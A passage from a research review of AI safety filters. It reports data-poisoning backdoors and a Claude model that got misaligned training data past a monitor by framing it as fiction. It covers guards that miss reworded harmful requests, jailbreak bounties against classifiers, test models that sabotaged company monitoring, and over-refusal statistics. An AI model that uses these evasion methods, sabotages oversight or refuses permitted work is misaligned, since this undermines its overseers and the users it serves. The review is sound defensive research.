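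The same selection probably makes the comparison with people unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the search selected for what surprises language models, not researchers. Some of the same things surprise both, though. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on the datasets easiest for the automated auditors and only 5 points above chance on the hardest.

Every dataset in the test had a side effect, so the results don't show the false-positive rate. An auditor that predicted a terrible side effect for every dataset might do well on this test but be useless to a developer. The datasets that all three auditors missed were also less dependable. Only 53% of them had the intended effect on all five other models, compared with 84% of those that the auditors predicted correctly.

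### Misbehaviour disguised as fiction

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had a Claude model write fine-tuning data to make a small research model misaligned. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen real training data. Claude had access to this monitor and could keep trying to get data past it.

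Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by putting the misbehaviour into fiction and role-play. Unlike the bird names and the number lists, these texts contained the behaviour, but the monitor apparently accepted it because a character was doing it. Human readers are often right to make that judgement, since a novel about a fraudster doesn't recommend fraud. But a model trained to write a character's part may learn to act like the character.

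Blocking fiction and role-play altogether would also remove stories like the ones that improved the models of Tice and colleagues.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues point out that the test was deliberately one-sided. An outside attacker would not normally have a copy of the monitor to practise on, and the monitor is only one of several defenses at Anthropic. The result is best read as a lower limit on what a capable model can get past this kind of filter when it has many attempts. Anthropic can also use the successful examples to improve the monitor.

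### When clean data makes the effect stronger

Mixing doubtful data with plenty of clean data sometimes makes it safer. In a 2025 subliminal learning experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, the trait almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without it. But Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data has the opposite effect.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a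 prompt contains a particular trigger.

A model trained for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German, so the extra training time was not the reason.

They attribute this to the original lists always combining the number task with the name Michael, so the training data doesn't show which of the two goes with German. The task makes up much more of each prompt than the name does, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change to the model. That link has no visible effect in ordinary conversations because they contain no number task. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name can explain the difference.

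A simple statistical model of this process gives the same pattern. With the constants the researchers chose for illustration, a student would show about 3% of the teacher's trait without the clean lists and about 76% with them.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. The team trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, some of which had a white patch in one corner and were wrongly labelled 7. When they tested it on patched digits of other kinds, which had never been mislabelled in training, it classified 9.8% of them as 7s. After the team added correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, that share rose to 60.5%.

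In a third experiment, the training examples showed a model exploiting flaws in a task's grading, under a prompt that asked it to. Qwen3-8B trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples were mixed in, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but stayed near its original level under an ordinary one.

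The clean data usually had to resemble the doubtful data closely. General instruction data did not produce the German backdoor and had only a small effect in the experiment on exploiting grading. The language models were also small, and the researchers built the datasets themselves. It is unclear how often a real training mix would meet these conditions by accident. This could happen if a developer combined the outputs of several specialised models, each with its own recognisable style of prompt.

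A developer could check a new dataset by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. This is much more thorough than reading the documents, but the 5,000 lists would still have passed. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify where each example came from, to eliminate potential triggers, but they have not tested this.

### Catching the effect after training

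Developers can train the full model and then examine how it behaves instead of relying on predictions, and this works well for some of these effects. Wang and colleagues detected emergent misalignment with only 44 questions and removed it by further training on 200 harmless examples. The toxic persona feature sometimes signalled the problem before it appeared in the model's answers.

In a test of its pre-release audit, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company openly. When asked to repair a program that monitors AI systems for misbehaviour, one disabled the monitoring instead. The audit caught all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the company says the main limitation is the focus on overt sabotage. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with various hidden behaviours that researchers can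 use to compare auditing methods.

Behaviour that depends on a trigger is much harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, describes a GPT-4o model that became misaligned through training on flawed code. The researchers then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But when the prompt resembled the original coding data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned.

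This makes the quick recovery that Wang and colleagues reported less reassuring. A model can do well on the usual questions after extra training because the training removed the problem, or because those questions no longer trigger it. To find out which, a tester has to try prompts like those in the original data, but perhaps no one knows which data caused the problem.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low, but lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

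Once a tester has found bad behaviour, the next step is to trace it to its source. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. They are most useful when a few examples had a large effect. If 1,000 examples each contributed 0.01, none will stand out from the ordinary data, for the same reason that a filter could not pick them out before training. It may be easier to identify the dataset they came from.

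A dataset meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, according to Ye and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The data looked like ordinary training material unrelated to honesty, and the problem was discovered only after the model was in use. When Anthropic made Opus 4.8, it left out that part of the training, which also covered how to deal with hostile AI agents.

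The new model was more honest, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it did somewhat worse in adversarial situations and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. He thinks the missing training is the likely reason. If so, the same data made the model both better at resisting manipulation and less honest, and a filter that selects documents could not have kept one effect and removed the other.

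## Blunt and indirect wording in requests

People can ask for something openly or only hint at it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, defines a request's explicitness as how directly its wording states the aim, whatever the aim is. The table shows a harmless request at three levels of explicitness.

| Level | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Indirect | "What might someone do who had bought a kettle and then gone off it?" |
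| Direct | "How do I return a kettle for a refund?" |
| Blunt | "Tell me how to make the shop give me all my money back for this kettle." |

How explicit a request is does not determine whether it is harmful, since someone can ask bluntly for a refund or hint at a fraud. Explicitness also differs from politeness. "Could you please tell me how to return a kettle for a refund?" is more polite than "Tell me how to return a kettle for a refund," but just as explicit.

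Harmful requests in public test sets are usually explicit. Of the 647 harmful requests that Karne took from three such sets, 335 were blunt in their original wording, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect. A guard model trained on similar examples can do well on them by treating explicit wording as a sign of harm.

### The same requests at three levels

Karne had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each request at the other two levels of explicitness. The indirect version could use a hypothetical or a pretext, but it had to ask for the same thing in the same detail. Two Claude models then scored how explicit each version was and checked that it still made the same request.

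Two people also checked 100 of the requests. They judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of cases, compared with 17% by chance, mostly because they often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons between the indirect version and the other two are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between the direct and blunt versions.

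Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests when they were indirect, 71 when they were direct and 12 when they were blunt. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form.

The indirect requests did get harmful answers. Karne graded the answers against the original request to test whether the indirect version was simply a milder request that the model was right to answer. Two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the 344 requests. Two people who each saw about 200 of the answers judged almost all of them to be usable help with the original request. The experiment doesn't show which part of the wording was responsible, because the indirect versions were also the longest and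 could include a pretext.

Next, Karne ran the same requests through four guard models: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary, harmless chatbot prompts. The table gives the percentage of the 647 harmful requests that each guard flagged.

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
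| Llama Guard 3 | 15 | 77 | 94 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40 | 89 | 99 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59 | 74 | 76 |

Wording affected gpt-oss-safeguard least, but its verdicts changed between runs for 17% to 25% of requests. Many of its scores were so close to the maximum that random variation decided some verdicts. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

### Which misses matter

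A filter on requests prevents a harmful answer only if it stops a request that the model would have answered. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 10. A filter that flags exactly those 90 has a recall of 90% but prevents no harmful answers.

For this reason, Karne measured recall separately on the requests that Gemma refused and the ones it answered. The comparison also included three filters that use Gemma's activations. Two are probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The first two columns of figures are percentages of the indirect requests. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer, and the last column shows how many of these got past each filter.

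| Filter | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26 | 4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55 | 26 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63 | 47 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63 | 55 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67 | 21 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71 | 22 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66 | 24 | 261 |

Every filter did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. A filter can miss most of these requests and still have a high AUROC, a common metric that gives the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on indirect requests but caught only 21% of the ones Gemma answered. This is possible because a filter can rank most harmful requests above most harmless ones and still place few of them above a threshold strict enough for live traffic.

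Gemma may have answered the milder requests, and the guards may have been right to flag those less often. To check this, Karne divided the requests into eight kinds of harm. Across the four guards combined, recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones for every kind. This makes severity a less likely explanation for the gap, though severity can also vary within a kind. With Qwen3-32B as the protected model, most of the gaps remained, but gpt-oss-safeguard caught refused and answered indirect requests about equally often.

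A looser threshold helps some guards more than others. When each guard was allowed to flag 10% of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 let through 272 of the 344 requests, while WildGuard let through only 39. The threshold accounts for much of the problem with WildGuard, but few services could accept flagging one ordinary request in ten.

Karne argues that catching a request the model would have refused anyway adds nothing. This is slightly overstated, because a flag can also help a company find someone who keeps trying to misuse its model. But for preventing harmful answers, recall on answered requests is clearly the better measure. This recall depends on the model behind the filter, so a guard's developer can't publish one figure that applies to every model.

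### What happens inside the guard

The probe results suggest that Gemma itself represents an indirect request as less harmful than a blunt one. Karne scored each request by how far its activations lay along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Across the 344 requests, the version that Gemma answered scored on average 3.8 standard deviations lower than the blunt version. A filter based on that score will tend to miss the same requests that Gemma does.

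To test whether explicitness could change a guard's verdict, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's activations. Karne first ran the blunt and indirect versions of half the requests through the guard and calculated the average difference between their activations. Karne then took the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered, and added this difference to their activations without changing the text. Qwen3Guard had flagged 26% of these requests before the change, and the table gives the percentage it flagged afterward.

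| What was added to the activations | At half strength | At full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between blunt and indirect harmful requests | 91 | 100 |
| The same, with its harm component removed | 57 | 85 |
| Difference between blunt and indirect harmless requests | 70 | 96 |
| A random change of the same size | 28 | 26 |

In the third row, adding the difference between two ways of wording a harmless request made the guard flag almost everything, even though that difference contains no harm. Explicitness alone doesn't seem to trigger the guard in ordinary use, since Qwen3Guard flagged only 1.4% of harmless prompts in their original wording. It may make the guard flag a request mainly when the subject already looks suspicious.

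Karne describes this experiment as consistent with the explanation, not proof of it. The experiment covers one guard and one way of changing activations. Removing a single harm component also doesn't remove all information about harm, which may be spread over several directions.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the explanation on 15 other open models and found that whether it holds depends on where a filter reads the activations. At the last token of the user's request, Latent Guard's score mostly reflected the request, and on prompts that some models refused and others answered, it did little to predict which models would refuse. This fits the explicitness account. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs ranked harmful requests better than Latent Guard did in all 15 models, so access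 to the activations had not helped Latent Guard capture more of a request's meaning.

Just before the reply begins, the score instead followed each model's own decision to refuse. A filter that reads the activations at that point largely measures the model's willingness to answer, so it misses harmful requests that the model is willing to answer. On reworded requests, the filter caught 44% of the harmful ones, while the models refused 32%, at the same rate of false alarms. But much of that gain came from requests that the models hedged on or partly refused. The score is therefore a useful early sign of a refusal but a poor independent check on the model.

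### Implied harm in instructions to robots

Some robots run on models that turn an instruction and camera images into movements. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) examines models of this kind that have no way to refuse, so a separate filter has to catch harmful instructions. The study shares an author and a method with the chatbot experiments, so it extends them but does not independently confirm them.

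The researchers used five tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on a stove. A language model wrote 51 reasons for doing a task that would make it harmful. Each reason had three versions, which implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it as the aim, and was matched with a harmless reason of similar length. The task stayed the same across versions, and one of the robot models, π0.5, completed it in 95% to 97% of runs whatever the reason. Two people who didn't know which version they were reading judged whether the speaker intended harm. The table shows the percentage of instructions that people and guards identified as harmful.

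| Reason given | People | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm implied | 82 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm stated as fact | 96 | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm announced | 100 | 92 | 98 | 94 |

People usually recognised the implied harm from the text and ordinary knowledge of the world, so the guards missed harm that they had enough information to detect. A filter lacks that information when the harm depends on who received a message, such as a babysitter or a stalker.

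However, the comparison is unfair to the guards, because people also judged 10% of the harmless instructions to be harmful, while the guards flagged none. Karne and Balaji reset the guards' thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions. When WildGuard flagged about 10% of those, only 13% of the runs with implied harm ended with the task done and no warning. WildGuard therefore did about as well as people at a similar false-positive rate. Llama Guard 3 still let through 62%. At false-positive rates of 1% to 3%, all the guards let through at least half. These rates are approximate because there were so few harmless instructions.

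A second robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, never completed a task that came with a reason, whether the reason was harmful or harmless. It apparently could not handle the extra sentence, which made it look perfectly safe when the reason was harmful.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

A filter that reacts to explicit wording can also block harmless requests that use violent or criminal words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests chatbots with 250 such requests of ten types, including figures of speech, video games, historical events and words with a second meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also includes 200 unsafe requests that differ as little as possible from the safe ones, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

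Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 22%. It often recognised that a question was about a video game and refused anyway. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to models being overly sensitive to particular words.

This problem has nearly disappeared from the leading models, at least on XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and they refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the safe requests. The four guards in the explicitness experiments flagged 0% to 4%. A guard that writes out its reasoning, described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), flagged 4.8%. Like HateCheck, XSTest has been public for years, and its requests are single sentences, so these results may not carry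 over to longer or less familiar requests.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) considered XSTest already too easy and generated a much larger set, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each one as several safe requests that a chatbot might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The set has 80,000 requests, including a hard subset of 1,319 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This would happen if the models differed mainly in how cautious they were and less in how well they could tell harmful requests from safe ones.

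The models that Jordan tested refused between 6.2% and 32.8% of the requests in the hard subset. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. So current models still refuse many requests that these test sets label as safe.

Some of those labels may be wrong. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the requests that passed the vote could be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be about 1,440 requests, more than the whole hard subset. The hard subset probably contains a higher share of labelling errors than the full set, because the researchers chose it from requests that models had refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful requests. Some of the refusals may therefore be correct.

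Jordan's results also separate the model's refusals from those of the filters around it. Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the hard OR-Bench requests, which are labelled safe, and Anthropic's separate classifier blocked another 17.4%. The classifier blocked slightly less of StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, at 16.3%, possibly because it covers only a few dangerous subjects, which the two sets contain in different proportions. Someone who saw only the overall refusal rate would attribute all the refusals to the model, although most came from the classifier.

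Some guards still flag harmless requests more often when they contain more suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless requests containing words common in prompt injections. The guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the requests with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%. ShieldGemma flagged none of the requests, but that doesn't show it would catch a real injection.

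Specialists are especially likely to need alarming words in their ordinary work. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts at several levels of risk. Three models refused more than half of the lowest-risk prompts, which were written as legitimate research requests. Across all levels, the models' refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Differences in ability alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range, so developers probably also chose very different levels of caution.

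### Training a guard at every level of directness

To make the guard less sensitive to wording, Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of requests. Karne used 450 of the harmful requests for training and the other 197 for testing. Gemma had answered 105 of the test requests in their indirect form. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard again flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

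The table gives the results as percentages. The last column is the average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests, from which Karne had removed anything close to the training text.

| Training examples | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest requests flagged | Recall on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46 |
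| Harmful requests at three levels | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55 |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 44 |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels, plus harmless ones with alarming words | 88 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52 |

In the second and third rows, the harmless examples were ordinary prompts in their usual wording. Training on the harmful requests in their original wording helped somewhat, but the guard began to flag many XSTest requests. None of the harmless examples had been chosen to contain alarming words, so the training data had few examples to keep the guard from treating the words themselves as signs of harm.

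Writing the harmful requests at all three levels raised recall on answered indirect requests from 24% to 98%. But every example with the new indirect wording was harmful, and the guard began to flag 16% of harmless indirect requests. When Karne also wrote the harmless examples at three levels, that figure fell to 1.1%, and recall on the answered indirect requests was 89%.

Developers who want fewer false alarms often add safe examples that look harmful, such as the thousands in OR-Bench. Adding 1,350 of these to the guard's training data barely changed its results on XSTest and erased all its gains on the other test sets. Recall on requests with a persuasive argument attached fell from 36% to 3.5%. OR-Bench requests tend to approach a harmful subject indirectly, as persuasive attacks do, so the guard apparently learned to treat that style as safe. The effect was even worse when Karne added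 the OR-Bench examples to the harmful requests in their original wording. The guard caught only about 4% of the answered indirect requests, far fewer than before any training.

These results suggest that any style that appears under only one label, whether "harmful" or "safe", can become a shortcut. In the last version, Karne therefore added 450 harmless requests containing alarming words, each at all three levels. This version also penalized changes to the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. False alarms on XSTest fell by half, to 4.8%, but were still well above the original 0.4%, and recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%.

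The recall of 89% may be somewhat optimistic, because the same method produced the indirect requests for training and testing. A guard could partly have learned to recognise that method's wording of harmful requests. The other test sets are a better guide to new kinds of wording, and there the gain from using three levels under both labels was about 11 percentage points. The pattern was similar when Karne trained Llama Guard 3, but the side effects were larger. With three levels under both labels, Llama Guard 3 flagged 30% of the XSTest requests, and adding the penalty and the requests with alarming words reduced this only to 13%.

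Mishra and colleagues found a similar trade-off in activation probes trained partly on safe requests from over-refusal tests. The training made the probes much better at telling alarming harmless requests from harmful ones, but it shifted the false alarms to harmless requests written in the style of an attack. At a threshold suited to the alarming requests, one probe flagged 59% of the attack-style ones, while the models themselves refused about 4%.

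Training on both harmful and harmless examples doesn't guarantee that a guard treats normal and altered writing equally either. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) trained a small Russian and English guard on both kinds of example, with the same alterations to spelling and characters in each. The guard wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless Russian requests in normal writing but 13% of altered ones, and it missed 13% of altered harmful requests. Four larger guards wrongly flagged 3% to 5% of the altered harmless requests but missed 15% to 24% of the altered harmful ones. The small guard caught more harmful requests but raised more false alarms, as it would if its developers had lowered the threshold for flagging.

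## Answers and steps judged without their context

Training an output classifier on more kinds of wording doesn't help if its input leaves out necessary context. Suppose the classifier receives only the reply "Yes, all of them, by Friday." This is ordinary advice if the user asked "Should I return my library books?", but it is advice to destroy evidence if the user asked "Should I delete the customer records before the auditors arrive?" The reply is the same in both cases, so nobody could judge it without the question.

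The unit of judgement is everything a filter takes as input for a single verdict. It can be as small as one answer or as large as everything one customer has ever asked.

| Unit of judgement | What the filter reads together | What it still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The model's reply | The question |
| One exchange | The question and the reply | Earlier turns |
| One conversation | All turns so far | The user's other conversations |
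| One task | Every step an AI agent takes | What the owner of the files and accounts permits |
| One account | Everything one customer has sent | The same person's other accounts |

In the earlier notation, a larger unit moves part of the context *c* into the text *x*. This could only help an ideal filter, which could ignore anything it didn't need. But a real filter has to find the relevant parts, and someone has to collect and store the extra text.

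### Written rules and a check at every token

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, show the effect of judging a whole exchange instead of an answer alone. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), judged requests and answers separately.

The team started with a "constitution", written rules listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests covering both lists, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and added generated attacks, so that the same meaning appeared in many forms.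 They then fine-tuned one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers.

Users see the text as the model writes it, so the output classifier predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the classifier's score exceeds a threshold.

To test an early prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that gets harmful answers to most questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use.

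The team then built a more practical version with a longer list of permitted content and a smaller underlying model. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The 4,720 hours of attacks did not test this version.

Anthropic also held a public challenge in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part over eight days and one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

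### Judging an answer beside its question

Checking requests and answers separately was not enough, because each can look harmless when the harm lies in how they relate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request first, then checks the answer against it in small batches of tokens as the answer is generated. For this they used an ordinary input classifier with no special training.

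They later reduced the system's compute, first by putting a small classifier in front of a larger one and then by putting an activation probe in front. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Production queries refused (%) |
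|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The exchange classifier's discovery rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but it rests on only two vulnerabilities, which is weak evidence of an improvement. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four. If discoveries were independent, chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The exchange classifier also read answers with a larger model than the old output classifier did, which explains why it used more compute and may account for some of the gain.

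The combined results from the three later designs give better evidence. Attackers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, whereas the old rate would have produced about 19. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but the protected models and some of the questions also changed between tests.

The size of the reported improvements depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to their own exchange classifier, but the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the separate classifiers. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham's team ran the old design, it refused only 0.073% of production queries, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

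The probe must give a score after every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

To avoid this, the team gave each token a training weight proportional to *e*^*z*, where *z* is the probe's current log-odds that the exchange is harmful. A token with log-odds of +4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with log-odds of −4. This weighting barely penalises the probe for giving the opening paragraph a low score, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer. The team also averaged the log-odds over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

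In production, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The final score for those exchanges weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. On past attacks, this kind of combination worked better than either part alone because the two tended to make different mistakes.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, but they had spent more than twice as long on the first prototype. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort. Nobody has shown that similar effort would fail against the final system. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers it was compared with, so scientists may get more of the remaining false alarms.

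Judging a single exchange can still miss harm when someone works towards a harmful answer over many turns. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that a model's internal signs of harm shift during such conversations and often differ from those learned on single prompts, so a probe trained on single prompts can miss them. But the signs became easier to separate as the conversations went on, which suggests that training probes on whole conversations could help.

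### When each step of a task looks routine

AI agents add another difficulty because they carry out tasks by editing files and running programs. An agent asked to tidy up a company's computers might list old accounts, change some permissions, and then delete a folder. Each step could be routine maintenance on its own, but together they could lock the owner out.

For *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 harmful tasks made up of plausible steps. They generated more than 8,000 candidates, ran them in isolated test environments, and used language models and human reviewers to select the final set. They then gave guard models descriptions of the first step, then the first two, and so on. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each guard flagged.

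| Guard | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 4 | 12 | 22 | 27 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 |

No guard flagged more than 5% of the first steps, which is appropriate if those steps really are routine. The last column is more worrying, because even the best guard missed 73% of the tasks when given the description of every step.

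Even then, the guards may have lacked some of the evidence. They received the descriptions but no record of what the agent found or did, and many tasks required the agent to inspect files. A larger guard can't infer the contents of a file it never receives, which may be one reason the larger versions of Qwen3Guard did no better. Feng and colleagues suspect the training data instead, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The experiment also included no harmless tasks, so the false-positive rates are unknown.

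Gemini 3 Flash judged the agents' actual runs, including their actions and results. For one model running in three agent programs, it found harm in 23% to 34% of cases after the first step and in 43% to 64% over the full run. Gemini was also told the harmful aim of each task, so these results probably overstate what an ordinary monitor could detect.

Guards built for agents receive more of this information. The one in *ToolSafe* (2026) reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the agent's proposed action. It first judges whether the request is harmful, then whether the action is connected to a third-party attack, and finally whether the action is safe.

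Training for the task also helps, even for small models. A guard with 4 billion parameters in *StepGuard* (2026) reached 83.0% accuracy on whole runs and 84.8% on single steps. These scores come from different tests than AgentHazard, so they don't show how many AgentHazard tasks the guard would catch. The same study found that another agent guard was more accurate than its base model on whole runs but less accurate on single steps. A developer who needs to stop an action before it happens therefore can't rely on a good score on completed runs.

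### What the owner permits

A safety filter that reads every step an agent takes may still lack information about what the agent's owner allows. Zhang and Jiang's *Owner-Harm* gives the example of an agent that forwards an email to an outside address, which may be harmless if the address belongs to the owner's accountant but may be a leak if it belongs to a stranger.

According to the paper, a filter needs three kinds of information: which data and other resources belong to the owner, whom the owner trusts with them, and which actions the owner has authorised. The paper argues that any classifier without this information will miss some harm to the owner.

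The argument starts from two owners for whom the same action has different consequences. A classifier that sees only the action must treat both cases the same way, so it must be wrong about one of them. That mistake can be a false alarm instead of a miss. A classifier that blocks every email to an outside address misses none of these leaks, but it also stops the owner from writing to the accountant. The proposition is correct only if it says that the classifier must either miss some harm or block something harmless.

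The argument also doesn't show how often such pairs occur. An action may contain enough clues to suggest that harm is likely, even without information about the owner's permissions. Zhang and Jiang tested this with 27 attacks from AgentDojo, a public test that hides instructions in material an agent reads. A general language model without access to the owner's permissions caught 16, while their own system, which relied partly on fixed rules, caught four.

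The general model had an easier task, because it read a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's action. It also flagged about 16% of harmless cases in a separate test. Still, its result suggests that missing permissions don't explain most of the misses by Zhang and Jiang's system. Zhang and Jiang attribute the misses mainly to rules that were written for one set of tools and failed on another.

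A filter given the missing information may still not use it. When the researchers added the user's goal to their system's input as plain text, the system caught about one of 12 attacks, no better than before. They conclude that the filter needs to compare the goal with the proposed action explicitly. Twelve attacks are too few to settle this, and the researchers never gave the system the owner's permissions, which differ from the user's goal.

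In the email example, a filter may not need to understand much. If the owner keeps a list of approved recipients, an ordinary program can check the address against it. That would catch the email to the stranger, but not a confidential file sent to an approved recipient who should not have it.

### Following an account over time

Someone can also split a harmful project across separate conversations. Before the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 did so, he asked ChatGPT several questions. One was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which many people might ask for ordinary reasons.

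Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested filters that track an account across its requests. They took difficult biology and cybersecurity questions, some that leading models refused and some that they answered, and split them into smaller requests. A version of Llama Guard 3 trained on such requests scored each one. For every simulated user, the filter kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and passed them together to a model that judged the user.

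The table gives the AUROC, for which random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model that gives the verdict | One request | The most suspicious requests from an account |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, with extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

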